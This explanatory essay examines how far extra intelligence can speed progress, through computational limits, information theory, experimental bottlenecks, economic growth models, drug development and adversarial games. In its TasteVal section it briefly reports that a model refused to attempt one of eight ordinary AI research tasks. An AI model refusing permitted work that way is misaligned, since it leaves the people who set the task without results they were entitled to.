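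In November 2026 Anthropic published a faster attack on some lattice problems, found by an internal Claude model. The attack needs a quantum computer, and its running time grows quasi-polynomially, which means faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. For example, at $n = 1{,}024$ the quasi-polynomial function $n^{\log_2 n}$ equals $2^{100}$, while $2^n$ equals $2^{1024}$. Even $2^{100}$ steps would take 40,000 years on a machine that performed $10^{18}$ a second. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the current American standards, but expected it to improve. So extra intelligence made these problems easier, but not yet by enough to let anyone read encrypted messages.

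### Simulating matter

An agent that could simulate molecules exactly could test new drugs and materials without a laboratory. Physicists know the equations, but solving them exactly takes an enormous amount of computation. Describing $n$ interacting particles that each have two possible states can take $2^n$ numbers. Storing that many numbers for 50 particles would take about 18 million gigabytes of memory, and 300 particles would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which need less computation but are less reliable.

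| Method | How the cost grows | Cost of doubling the system | What a thousandfold increase in computing buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact description of two-state particles | $2^n$ | The square of the old cost | About 10 more particles |
| Coupled cluster, a highly accurate approximation | $n^7$ | 128 times | A system 2.7 times as large |
| Density functional theory, the usual choice for materials | $n^3$ | 8 times | A system 10 times as large |
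| Classical force fields, which leave out the electrons | roughly $n$ | 2 times | A system 1,000 times as large |

*Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), by the computational physicist and blogger titotal, argues that a superintelligence could not rely on simulation alone to invent a weapon or a new material, and would need experiments. Titotal's evidence includes errors in calculated band gaps. A band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can move freely through a material, and it determines whether the material works in a solar cell. The common forms of density functional theory put silicon's band gap at about 0.6 electronvolts, but the measured value is 1.1.

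The argument is strong against an agent that tries to compute everything from first principles, but weaker against one that learns from measurements, as AlphaFold did, or corrects the systematic errors of a fast approximate method. Quantum computers could simulate many quantum processes without the exponential growth in computation, though finding a molecule's lowest-energy state may remain hard even for them. They help much less with a blind search through $2^n$ combinations, where the best possible quantum method takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps.

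### Processes without shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, makes a broader claim that he calls computational irreducibility. He holds that for many processes, the quickest way to find out what will happen is to work through every step. His standard examples are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its neighbours'.

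Some such systems are reducible. Under Wolfram's Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule draws a pattern of nested triangles, and anyone can find the colour of a cell after a million steps by comparing two 20-digit binary numbers. Under Rule 30, a cell with a white left neighbour turns black if it or its right neighbour is black, and a cell with a black left neighbour turns black only if both are white. The pattern looks random, and nobody has found a shortcut for computing the colour of its central cell. Simulating a million steps takes about $10^{12}$ cell updates.

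Nobody has proved that Rule 30 has no shortcut, so its irreducibility is a conjecture, but there are proofs for some other processes. Matthew Cook showed that a related system, Rule 110, can carry out any computation. By a classic theorem, some computations can't be done in far fewer steps, so no general shortcut works for everything Rule 110 might do.

Irreducibility limits prediction even when a forecaster knows the starting state perfectly, unlike chaos, where the difficulty is measuring that state. She still has to compute every step, so she can predict the outcome only if her computer runs through the steps faster than the process itself does. A computer can easily do this for a million steps of Rule 30, but simulating every atom in a living cell that fast is hopeless.

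### Choosing systems that are easy to compute

A builder doesn't have to predict every possible system, because she can choose one she understands. Engineers make bridges from regular beams whose loads they can calculate. The voltages in a computer chip fluctuate, but each circuit treats anything near the high voltage as a 1 and anything near the low voltage as a 0, so small errors die out instead of growing. The designer can then work out what billions of transistors will do from simple logic.

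The same applies to proteins. There are about $10^{130}$ possible chains of 100 amino acids, and no one could predict how all of them behave. But a designer needs only one chain that works, so she can ignore every chain whose shape her methods predict poorly. A more intelligent designer can find more systems that are both useful and easy to predict.

But she can't always choose the system. A doctor has to treat the body the patient has, and a codebreaker faces a problem that someone else chose because it is hard. Avoiding everything that is hard to compute may also mean missing the best designs. Copper oxides, which experimenters found to be superconductors in 1986, still conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than any other known material at ordinary pressure. Standard density functional theory wrongly predicts that the insulating compounds they derive from are metals.

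## How much can extra thinking draw from limited data?

A van driver with a full list of distances lacks only computing steps. An agent with unlimited computing power and few observations has the opposite problem, and information theory sets a limit on what it can learn. The mutual information between some data $X$ and a fact about the world $Y$, written $I(X;Y)$, is the average number of bits of uncertainty about $Y$ that knowing $X$ removes. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. According to the data-processing inequality, any procedure $t$ that works on the data alone satisfies

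$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Sorting the data, averaging them or thinking about them for a century can't make them more informative about the world. An analyst who uses outside knowledge may do better, but that knowledge is extra data.

### Telling two coins apart

Suppose a coin lands heads either 50 or 51 per cent of the time, and someone wants to know which. The share of heads in $n$ tosses typically differs from the true rate by about one standard error, $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 tosses, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the two possible rates are two standard errors apart. Only the number of heads matters, because once that number is fixed, every order of heads and tails is equally likely with either coin. The natural rule is to choose 51 per cent if there are more than 5,050 heads. This rule is wrong about 16 per cent of the time whichever coin it is. By a theorem of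 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, no other rule has a lower error rate for both coins, so a superintelligence with only these tosses could not do better on both than a schoolchild applying the rule.

| Tosses | Chance of choosing the wrong coin |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16% |
| 40,000 | 2.3% |
| 90,000 | 0.13% |

The mathematician John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads. That result is about twice as likely from a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time as from a fair one, but the extra heads were probably luck. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses of 44 kinds of coin, of which 50.01 per cent were heads but 50.8 per cent landed with the same side up as at the start. Nobody can look for that bias in Kerrich's results, because he didn't record which side each toss started on. The surveys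 of American families had the same problem, because they didn't record the neighbour who got Lola ready for school.

### Information that an agent can't yet use

The inequality limits what data contain, but an agent may be far from using all of it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a message encrypted with a public key. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the text, so the encrypted version has exactly as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code.

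They therefore define usable information relative to a set of prediction methods $\mathcal{V}$ that the agent is able to use:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$$

The first term on the right is the error of the agent's best prediction of $Y$ without the data, and the second is the error with the data. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, the difference is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only methods the agent can carry out, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. Extra thinking therefore adds nothing for the coin, because counting heads already extracts all the information in the flips, but it may add a great deal when the pattern is hard to find.

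### The most efficient learner

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a learner that uses data as efficiently as possible on average. It starts with every computer program that might have produced the data as a hypothesis. A program $L$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-L}$, so one that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The learner discards every program that contradicts the data and predicts what comes next by averaging the predictions of the rest, in proportion to their weights.

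This limits the learner's mistakes. Suppose a program of $K$ bits generates the data. Its weight is $2^{-K}$, and the learner never discards it. Whenever the learner gives less than even odds to what happens next, more than half the remaining weight disappears. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below $2^{-K}$, so this happens at most $K$ times. A law that takes 1,000 bits to write down could surprise the learner at most 1,000 times, however long the learner watched.

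Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI uses the same weights to choose actions. It calculates how much reward each plan would earn if each program were true, and picks the plan with the highest weighted average. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, treat AIXI as the theoretical end point of intelligence, because no agent earns more reward on average across all computable environments when simpler environments are weighted more heavily. The bound applies only to that average, so a specialised program may beat AIXI in one field. A fair comparison with a trained system would give AIXI the same training data.

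Nobody can build AIXI, even with an arbitrarily large computer. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing its next prediction might print it on the next step or never, and no general method can tell which. Researchers can approximate AIXI by limiting the programs' length and running time, but each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try. Genewein and colleagues mention more sophisticated approximations, and suggest that training a large model to predict internet text is a rough approximation too.

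The bound is also least definite when data are scarce. A law that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The difference is at most the length of a program that translates between the two, so enough data will outweigh it. But a 100-bit translator can change the relative weights of two theories by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, which a few observations won't overcome. Two ideal learners using different languages could then draw different conclusions from the same few facts.

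### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks people come nowhere near this bound. In his story *That Alien Message*, the average person has an IQ of 140 and the stars begin to flicker, one each second. The flickers form a grid of about 4.2 million bits. After years of work, people are left with two theories, that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or that it is a kind of computation. A second grid arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. By the fifth, the grids look almost exactly as people expect. They eventually conclude that they live inside a simulation, and outwit the much slower aliens who run it.

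Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein wasted most of the information in what he saw. A superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam, he claims, would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He accepts that one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Even so, 1,000 bits could in principle single out one theory among $2^{1000}$, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

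The argument depends on how many of those bits bear on the laws of physics. Kerrich's 10,000 tosses take 10,000 bits to record, but on average a record of that length supplies only about 3 bits of evidence on whether a coin lands heads 50 or 51 per cent of the time. In the story, the aliens are trying to teach, and their grids show objects moving under simple laws. The people in the story also spend years on the first grid without settling on a theory, until new data let them choose one.

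titotal, the physicist who doubted that simulation could replace laboratories, argues that a webcam could not supply the evidence. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with billions of times more. On video they would simply fall side by side, which is also what they would do in an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground pulled on everything equally. The theory that masses attract each other requires an enormous unseen mass below the picture. Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built balance with heavy balls, shielded from draughts, to measure the attraction between objects in a room. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's took observations such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. More frames of the apple would hardly help, because after the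 first twenty or so each adds very little.

Probability theory makes the objection precise. Evidence multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they give to what happened. If both theories give the frames the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Defenders of the story reply that general relativity might start with good odds, because its equations may look simple to a mind that already knows the geometry of curved space well. They may be right, but then the learner would favor general relativity because of its starting assumptions, not because of the frames.

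titotal is arguing against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, since he reads the passage as saying that the learner would give the correct theories a high probability. Inventing a theory takes little data, while confirming it takes the right data. On this reading, the superintelligence could list general relativity early and still be unable to confirm it. The list would be worth having, because it would show which observation to make next.

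### Predictive efficiency

Data also differ in how much effort it takes to use them. Computational mechanics, a framework for describing the structure of processes, measures this with three quantities. The first is $E = I(X;Y)$, the information that the past $X$ holds about the future $Y$. The second groups together all pasts that lead to the same forecast. A forecaster needs to remember only which group the past belongs to, and $C$ is the average number of bits this takes. Predictive efficiency is the ratio

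$$\eta = \frac{E}{C}$$

In a town where sunny and rainy days are equally common and tomorrow's weather matches today's nine times in ten, a forecaster needs to remember only today's weather, so $C$ is 1 bit. Knowing today's weather reduces the uncertainty about tomorrow's from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so $E$ is 0.53 bits and $\eta$ is 0.53.

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin 100 times and then lights a green lamp with probability equal to the share of heads. The forecaster has to remember the number of heads, which takes about 4.4 bits. The share is nearly always close to a half, so $E$ is only 0.007 bits and $\eta$ is about 0.0017.

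| | Weather | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses with no memory | 50% | 50% |
| Correct guesses with 1 bit of memory | 90% | 54% |
| Correct guesses with full memory | 90% | 54% |
| Memory needed for the best possible forecast | 1 bit | 4.4 bits |

For the lamp, the single bit that records whether heads outnumbered tails already provides nearly two thirds of the available information. The other 3.4 bits let the forecaster give more precise odds but don't improve the guesses. An expert on the lamp could therefore know far more than a beginner but predict hardly any better.

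The ratio counts memory but not the computation needed to find the pattern. If an encrypted message means either "attack" or "wait", remembering its meaning takes one bit, but working it out may take more computation than anyone can do. Thinking that falls short of breaking the code gains nothing, even though breaking it would reveal the whole message. So when extra thinking has gained little in a field, there may be almost nothing left to find, as with the lamp, or there may be a lot left that takes much more thinking to reach, as with the code.

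### Choosing what to observe

An agent that can gather new data has more ways to use its intelligence. The essay *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into how many observations someone makes, how much general insight they extract from each, and how well they choose what to observe. The data-processing inequality limits only the insight extracted from each observation.

Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing a mixture of drops from half the samples shows which half contains the virus, and repeating this on the half that contains it finds the sample in 10 tests. A yes-or-no result gives at most one bit of information, and identifying one sample among 1,000 takes almost 10 bits, so no plan can guarantee success in fewer tests. Good design therefore cuts the number of tests about 50-fold, but greater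 intelligence can't reduce it further without a more informative test.

Better instruments raise the limit on how much thinking can draw from a given number of observations. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery predicted the same-side bias in coin tosses long before anyone had tossed enough coins to establish it. They filmed tosses at high speed, tied ribbons to coins to measure their wobble, and worked out from the physics that a coin should land on its starting side about 51 per cent of the time. Their theory and a modest number of informative observations gave nearly the same answer as the 350,757 tosses that Bartoš and colleagues later recorded.

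Old data can also become more useful when combined with other information. If someone encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message and uses the key only once, neither the encrypted text nor the key alone reveals anything about what the message says, but anyone who has both can read it. In a less extreme case from science, astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein showed in 1915 that his theory explained it.

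Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose experiments. They set eight open-ended AI research problems, including choosing training data and training language models, and allowed 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip for each attempt. The people and models tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran every experiment, to separate judgement from programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

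Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline, typically needing less than half as much to reach the same score. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. The model refused to attempt one of the eight tasks. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of the computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

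One test of extra thinking made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) or the current experiment had finished. It used computing 1.38 times as efficiently as at its usual highest setting, but the total cost was 53 per cent higher. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero. With the extra reasoning, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and decided in advance when to stop an experiment.

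A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given earlier results from the same project. Predicting no change from the previous score gave an average error of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is the typical change between earlier scores. Repeating 24 experiments nine times each showed that chance alone accounts for an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half the gap between these two errors, so better judgement can still reduce the number of experiments needed, but noise limits the reduction.

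These tasks gave quick and clear feedback, which favours the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. However, the experts had seen the rule, and the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified introduced a component that was new to the literature.

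Skill at judging which ideas are worth pursuing is harder to measure, because experts often disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that human researchers agree with those preferences only 77 per cent of the time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published research but did far worse on concrete approaches. Both benchmarks reward agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than those people would also lose marks for disagreeing with them.

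## When do experiments and physical work set the pace?

Even a researcher who always picked the best experiment would have to wait for its result. Bacteria take time to divide, and a trial of a drug that prevents heart attacks has to run until some untreated patients have had one. A more intelligent agent may waste less time between these steps, but the steps themselves can take just as long.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence as economists think about labour, land or machines. An air force needs planes and pilots, so once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots achieves little. Extra intelligence likewise achieves little when something else the task needs is in short supply. Amodei names five factors that could hold back a very intelligent AI, and suggests ways around most of them.

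| Limit | Amodei's example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time, and many have to follow one another | Laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them | A bigger accelerator, built sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could forecast three orbiting bodies only slightly further ahead | In biology, tools that change one part of a cell at a time |
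| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments | A better trial system, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing outruns light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors | None |

He expects these factors to hold the AI back heavily at first, then less and less as it finds ways around them, though some will never disappear.

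He guesses that AI could make as much progress in biology in 5 to 10 years as human scientists would have made in 50 to 100. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene editor CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

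This evidence is suggestive but has other explanations. A scientist who makes one big discovery gets more money and better students for the next, and in hindsight it is easy to pick out the neglected clue that mattered from the thousands that didn't. Amodei himself is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

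### Kording and Marinescu's model

Kording and Marinescu (2025) state the argument mathematically in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual work. More intelligence makes physical work less wasteful, but it can't add anything once no waste is left. In *Intelligence saturation*, a post about the paper, Kording gives the example of a baseball player who would still miss some balls with an infinitely clever brain, because arms can move only so fast.

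If $P$ is the amount of physical work and $I$ the amount of intellectual work, total output is

$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $\tau$ is the weight of the physical sector. The number $\rho$ depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If physical work becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to intellectual work, the ratio of physical to intellectual work that firms use falls by about $\sigma$ per cent. With equal weights and an elasticity of one half, $\rho$ is −1 and the formula becomes

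$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/P + 0.5/I}$$

Suppose physical work $P$ stays at 1. Raising intellectual work $I$ from 1 to 10 lifts output from 1 to 1.82, and raising it to 100 lifts output only to 1.98. Output can never exceed 2 while $P$ is 1. At $I = 100$, doubling intellectual work again would add half a per cent to output, while doubling physical work would add 98 per cent. $I$ counts extra copies of an AI as well as smarter ones, so the model limits the returns to both.

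The result depends heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Output at $I = 10$ | Output at $I = 100$ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1.33 | 3.72 | 18.8 | None |

Suppose cognitive work keeps growing while physical work stays fixed. Whether output has a ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If it is below 1, the two are complements and output has a ceiling, although at 0.9 the ceiling is too high to matter much. If it is above 1, they are substitutes and output grows without limit. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, an estimate of how easily machines and workers replace each other in American manufacturing.

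The ceiling also depends on the weight given to the physical sector. Their main simulation uses 0.2, a value chosen for illustration. With an elasticity of 0.6 and both kinds of work starting at 1, that weight puts the ceiling at about 11, so output can still grow about elevenfold in a model where intelligence "saturates".

Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, and that Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 per cent of their time. Both findings are consistent with saturation. The Danish finding could also mean that early chatbots were not very capable or that workers were still learning to use them, so it can't show where a ceiling lies.

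### Amdahl's law

The same formula describes time. Suppose a project takes ten years, one of which is spent waiting for mice to grow old. If an AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 years, or 5.3 times as fast as before. If it does everything else a hundred times as fast, the project takes 1.09 years, or 9.2 times as fast. Even if it does everything else instantly, the project still takes a year.

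In general, let $s$ be the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and let the rest go $k$ times as fast. The new time is $s + (1-s)/k$ of the old one, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/s$, which is ten if a tenth of the project can't be sped up. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used it in the 1960s to argue that adding processors speeds up only the steps of a program that can run at the same time. The law is Kording and Marinescu's formula with an elasticity of one half, a physical weight of $s$ and $P$ fixed at 1.

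Amodei's tenfold acceleration of biology is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up no more than a tenth of the time research now takes. A hundredfold acceleration would require no more than a hundredth. The limit depends on the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence, because a laboratory with enough equipment can test 50 compounds in the time it takes to test one.

### Jones on bottlenecks in research

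*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025, due out in a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume) opens with Amodei's passage on marginal returns to intelligence. Jones asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress if its machines improved, assuming that the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is one half and that a third of research spending goes to things other than researchers.

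If all this equipment became infinitely good at the tasks it already does, research would go 2.25 times as fast (1.5 squared). The laboratory could move the third of its budget it spent on equipment to its researchers, giving them 1.5 times as much money. Each unit of their work would also produce 1.5 times as much progress, because the machine tasks would no longer slow it down. If AI did half of the machine tasks, and the rest still depended on things like centrifuges and telescopes, infinite intelligence would speed up research by only 44 per cent.

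The gains are much larger if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. If it takes over a share $a$ of those tasks and all machines become infinitely good, the speed-up is

$$\left(\frac{1.5}{1-a}\right)^2$$

which is 4 when AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, 9 when it takes over half, and 225 when it takes over nine tenths. To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to do slightly more than half of what researchers do now, however clever it was. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Greater intelligence can widen the range, but caring for mice or assembling a detector also takes hands.

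Jones supports the assumed elasticity with a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which the typical estimate was about one half. The study looked at how different people's contributions combine, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

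The model predicts large gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics, and modest gains where experiments are a large share of the work. Even modest gains can be worth a great deal. A 44 per cent speed-up would raise productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, and after 150 years living standards would be about 50 times today's instead of about 15 times.

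### AI-designed drugs

Drug development is a good test because AI has already made part of it much faster. Santoro (2026) cites Insilico Medicine, which reports going from choosing a target in the body to a drug candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months, work that used to take four to six years. Suppose a drug takes 12 years in all, and this part falls from 5 years to 1.5. Development then goes 1.4 times as fast. Even if this part took no time, development would go only 1.7 times as fast. Most of the remaining time goes to trials in people, and the last phase alone takes one to four years, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

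Trials also fail often, and intelligence might help by choosing better drugs to test. In Phase 1, which checks safety in a small group, AI-designed drugs succeed 80 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with about half for drugs in general. In Phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, they succeed about 40 per cent of the time. Santoro calls that the industry's ordinary rate, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports an average of 29 per cent from the data company PitchBook, which would make 40 per cent a real improvement. The data are too limited to tell, because PitchBook counted only ten completed trials by companies built around AI, and four successes in ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

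Santoro explains the pattern by what each phase tests. Whether a molecule is stable and binds to its target is mainly a matter of chemistry, where the rules are known and data are plentiful, but whether hitting that target changes the course of a disease depends on biology that people only partly understand. If this explanation is right, Phase 2 is limited mainly by a lack of knowledge about the body, and designing molecules faster means reaching that limit sooner.

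Results for individual drugs are mixed. Insilico's treatment for a lung disease did well in a mid-stage trial in 2025, but Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early-stage trial. As of autumn 2026, the tracker listed no AI-discovered drug with full US approval. A decision on zasocitinib, the drug closest to approval, is due in early 2027, though people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered.

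Santoro also cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI roughly doubles a drug's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10 per cent to 9–18 per cent. The estimate assumes that AI-designed drugs will succeed in Phase 3 at the usual rate, but nobody knows yet whether they will. If the estimate is right, the same number of candidates would yield about twice as many medicines, even if no trial ran faster.

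### Needing fewer experiments

Amdahl's law treats the time spent on experiments as fixed, but a cleverer researcher may need fewer experiments or be able to run them at the same time. In the earlier search for one infected blood sample among 1,000, suppose each sample is numbered in binary, which takes ten digits. A technician mixes drops from every sample whose first digit is 1, does the same for each of the other nine digits, and tests all ten mixtures at once. A positive test means that digit of the infected sample's number is 1, and a negative test means it is 0. The plan that halved the samples each time also used ten tests, but each had to wait for the result of the one before. If a test takes a day, testing the mixtures together cuts the search from ten days to one.

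A more effective drug can also be tested in a smaller trial. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to distinguish their effect from chance. The number of patients required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. By the usual standards, a trial needs about 400 people in each group if the drug improves patients' scores by a fifth of the standard deviation between patients, about 100 if the effect is twice as large, and about 25 if it is four times as large. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within a year, partly because they worked so well. But even a very effective drug for preventing dementia has to be tested for long enough to see who develops it.

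Simulation can replace some experiments. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026) describes AlphaFold as turning years of laboratory work into seconds of computing. In Kording and Marinescu's terms, a physical task has become an intellectual one, and they accept that such progress could make the physical and intellectual sectors easier to substitute for each other over time. But a drug designer needs to know much more than a protein's shape, and Jones uses AlphaFold as an example of a huge gain on a narrow task that does little to speed up the wider problem.

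Some companies now try to simulate the trials themselves. These simulations can take a month or less, while human trials take years, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials, aim to improve success of human*, a Reuters report from October 2026. One start-up, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several major trials before the results were known, and five of the first six were correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence. But regulators approve only about 12 per cent of the candidates that enter human trials, so even a moderately reliable way to identify failures would be valuable.

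### Robots and physical capacity

More physical capacity raises the limit on progress, and robots are the obvious way to add it. Early in 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost of making it by about 40 per cent. The robots let the AI test thousands of mixtures per round, but each round still took as long as the reactions did.

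An automated laboratory also depends on how well it interprets its results. Researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley reported in 2023 that the lab had made more than 35 of almost 60 target materials in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined its measurements concluded that it had discovered nothing new, mainly because its software had mistaken known compounds for new ones. The robots worked quickly, but the analysis was the weak point, so more intelligence would have helped.

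Kording and Marinescu expect physical capacity to grow slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, while the price of a given AI task has recently halved about every six months. A reader of Kording's post objected that robots may be limited mainly by their intelligence, in which case better AI would make existing machines far more useful.

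If that is right, $P$ in the model rises with $I$. Suppose, for illustration, that $P$ grows as the square root of $I$. Raising $I$ to 100 then raises $P$ to 10 and output to 18, rather than only to 1.98. Raising $I$ to 10,000 raises output to 198. Output no longer has a ceiling, but returns still diminish, because each hundredfold increase in $I$ raises output only about tenfold.

Physical capacity takes time to build, but it would grow exponentially if robots could build more robots. If a robot factory needed a year to build a copy of itself, one factory could become about 1,000 in ten years. If a better design cut the copying time to six months, one factory could become about a million in the same ten years, provided that land, energy and materials did not run out first.

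## Does intelligence pay more against an opponent than against nature?

A problem in nature doesn't get harder when someone gets better at solving it. Mice age at the same rate however clever the researcher is, and a drug that works today will still work after rival laboratories understand it. In an adversarial contest, such as a chess match or a price war, the opponent can also improve, so success depends on the agent's lead over the opponent rather than its absolute ability.

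Suppose an agent with intelligence $x$ succeeds at a natural task with probability $1 - e^{-x}$, and beats an opponent with intelligence $y$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(x-y)})$, which has the same form as the Elo formula. The table shows how many percentage points one more unit of intelligence adds to each probability.

| Agent's intelligence | Natural task | Opponent who stays at 3 | Opponent who has kept pace |
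|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 15 | 23 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 23 | 23 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 7 | 23 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 23 |

If an opponent doesn't improve, returns shrink once the agent is well ahead. In chess, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a better program wins hardly any more games against humans. If the opponent has kept pace, the next unit of intelligence always raises the agent's win rate by 23 percentage points, but if both sides gain that unit, each still wins half the time.

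Ord's picture of players putting tickets into a hat shows how much this rivalry can cost. Two firms compete for a prize $V$, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the tickets. If a ticket costs £1 and the firms spend $a$ and $b$, the first expects a profit of $Va/(a+b) - a$, which is highest when $Vb/(a+b)^2 = 1$. As the firms are alike, each spends $V/4$. For a £1 million prize, together they spend £500,000 and have the same chances as if neither had spent anything. If the number of tickets grows only as the 0.6th power of spending, as it does with computing power in chess, each firm still spends 15 per cent of the prize. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the spending, but it still grows in proportion to the prize, whereas a ceiling on a natural task would stop that growth.

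Some prizes go entirely to whoever ranks first. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract awarded to the best-scoring AI model. Even if all models approach the same maximum score, the leader keeps winning as its lead shrinks, unless chance affects the ranking.

### When no intelligence can win

Game theory sets a different kind of ceiling. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the first player chooses heads with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the first wins with probability

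$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

When $q$ is a half, this equals a half whatever $p$ is. A superintelligence therefore wins 50 per cent of its games on average against a child who actually tosses the coin, even if it can predict everything about the child except the toss.

Choosing at random is an equilibrium strategy here, meaning that if both players use it, neither can do better by switching. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has such strategies. A player who uses one is guaranteed at least a fixed average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. In noughts and crosses the value is a draw, so even a genius can't beat a careful human at it.

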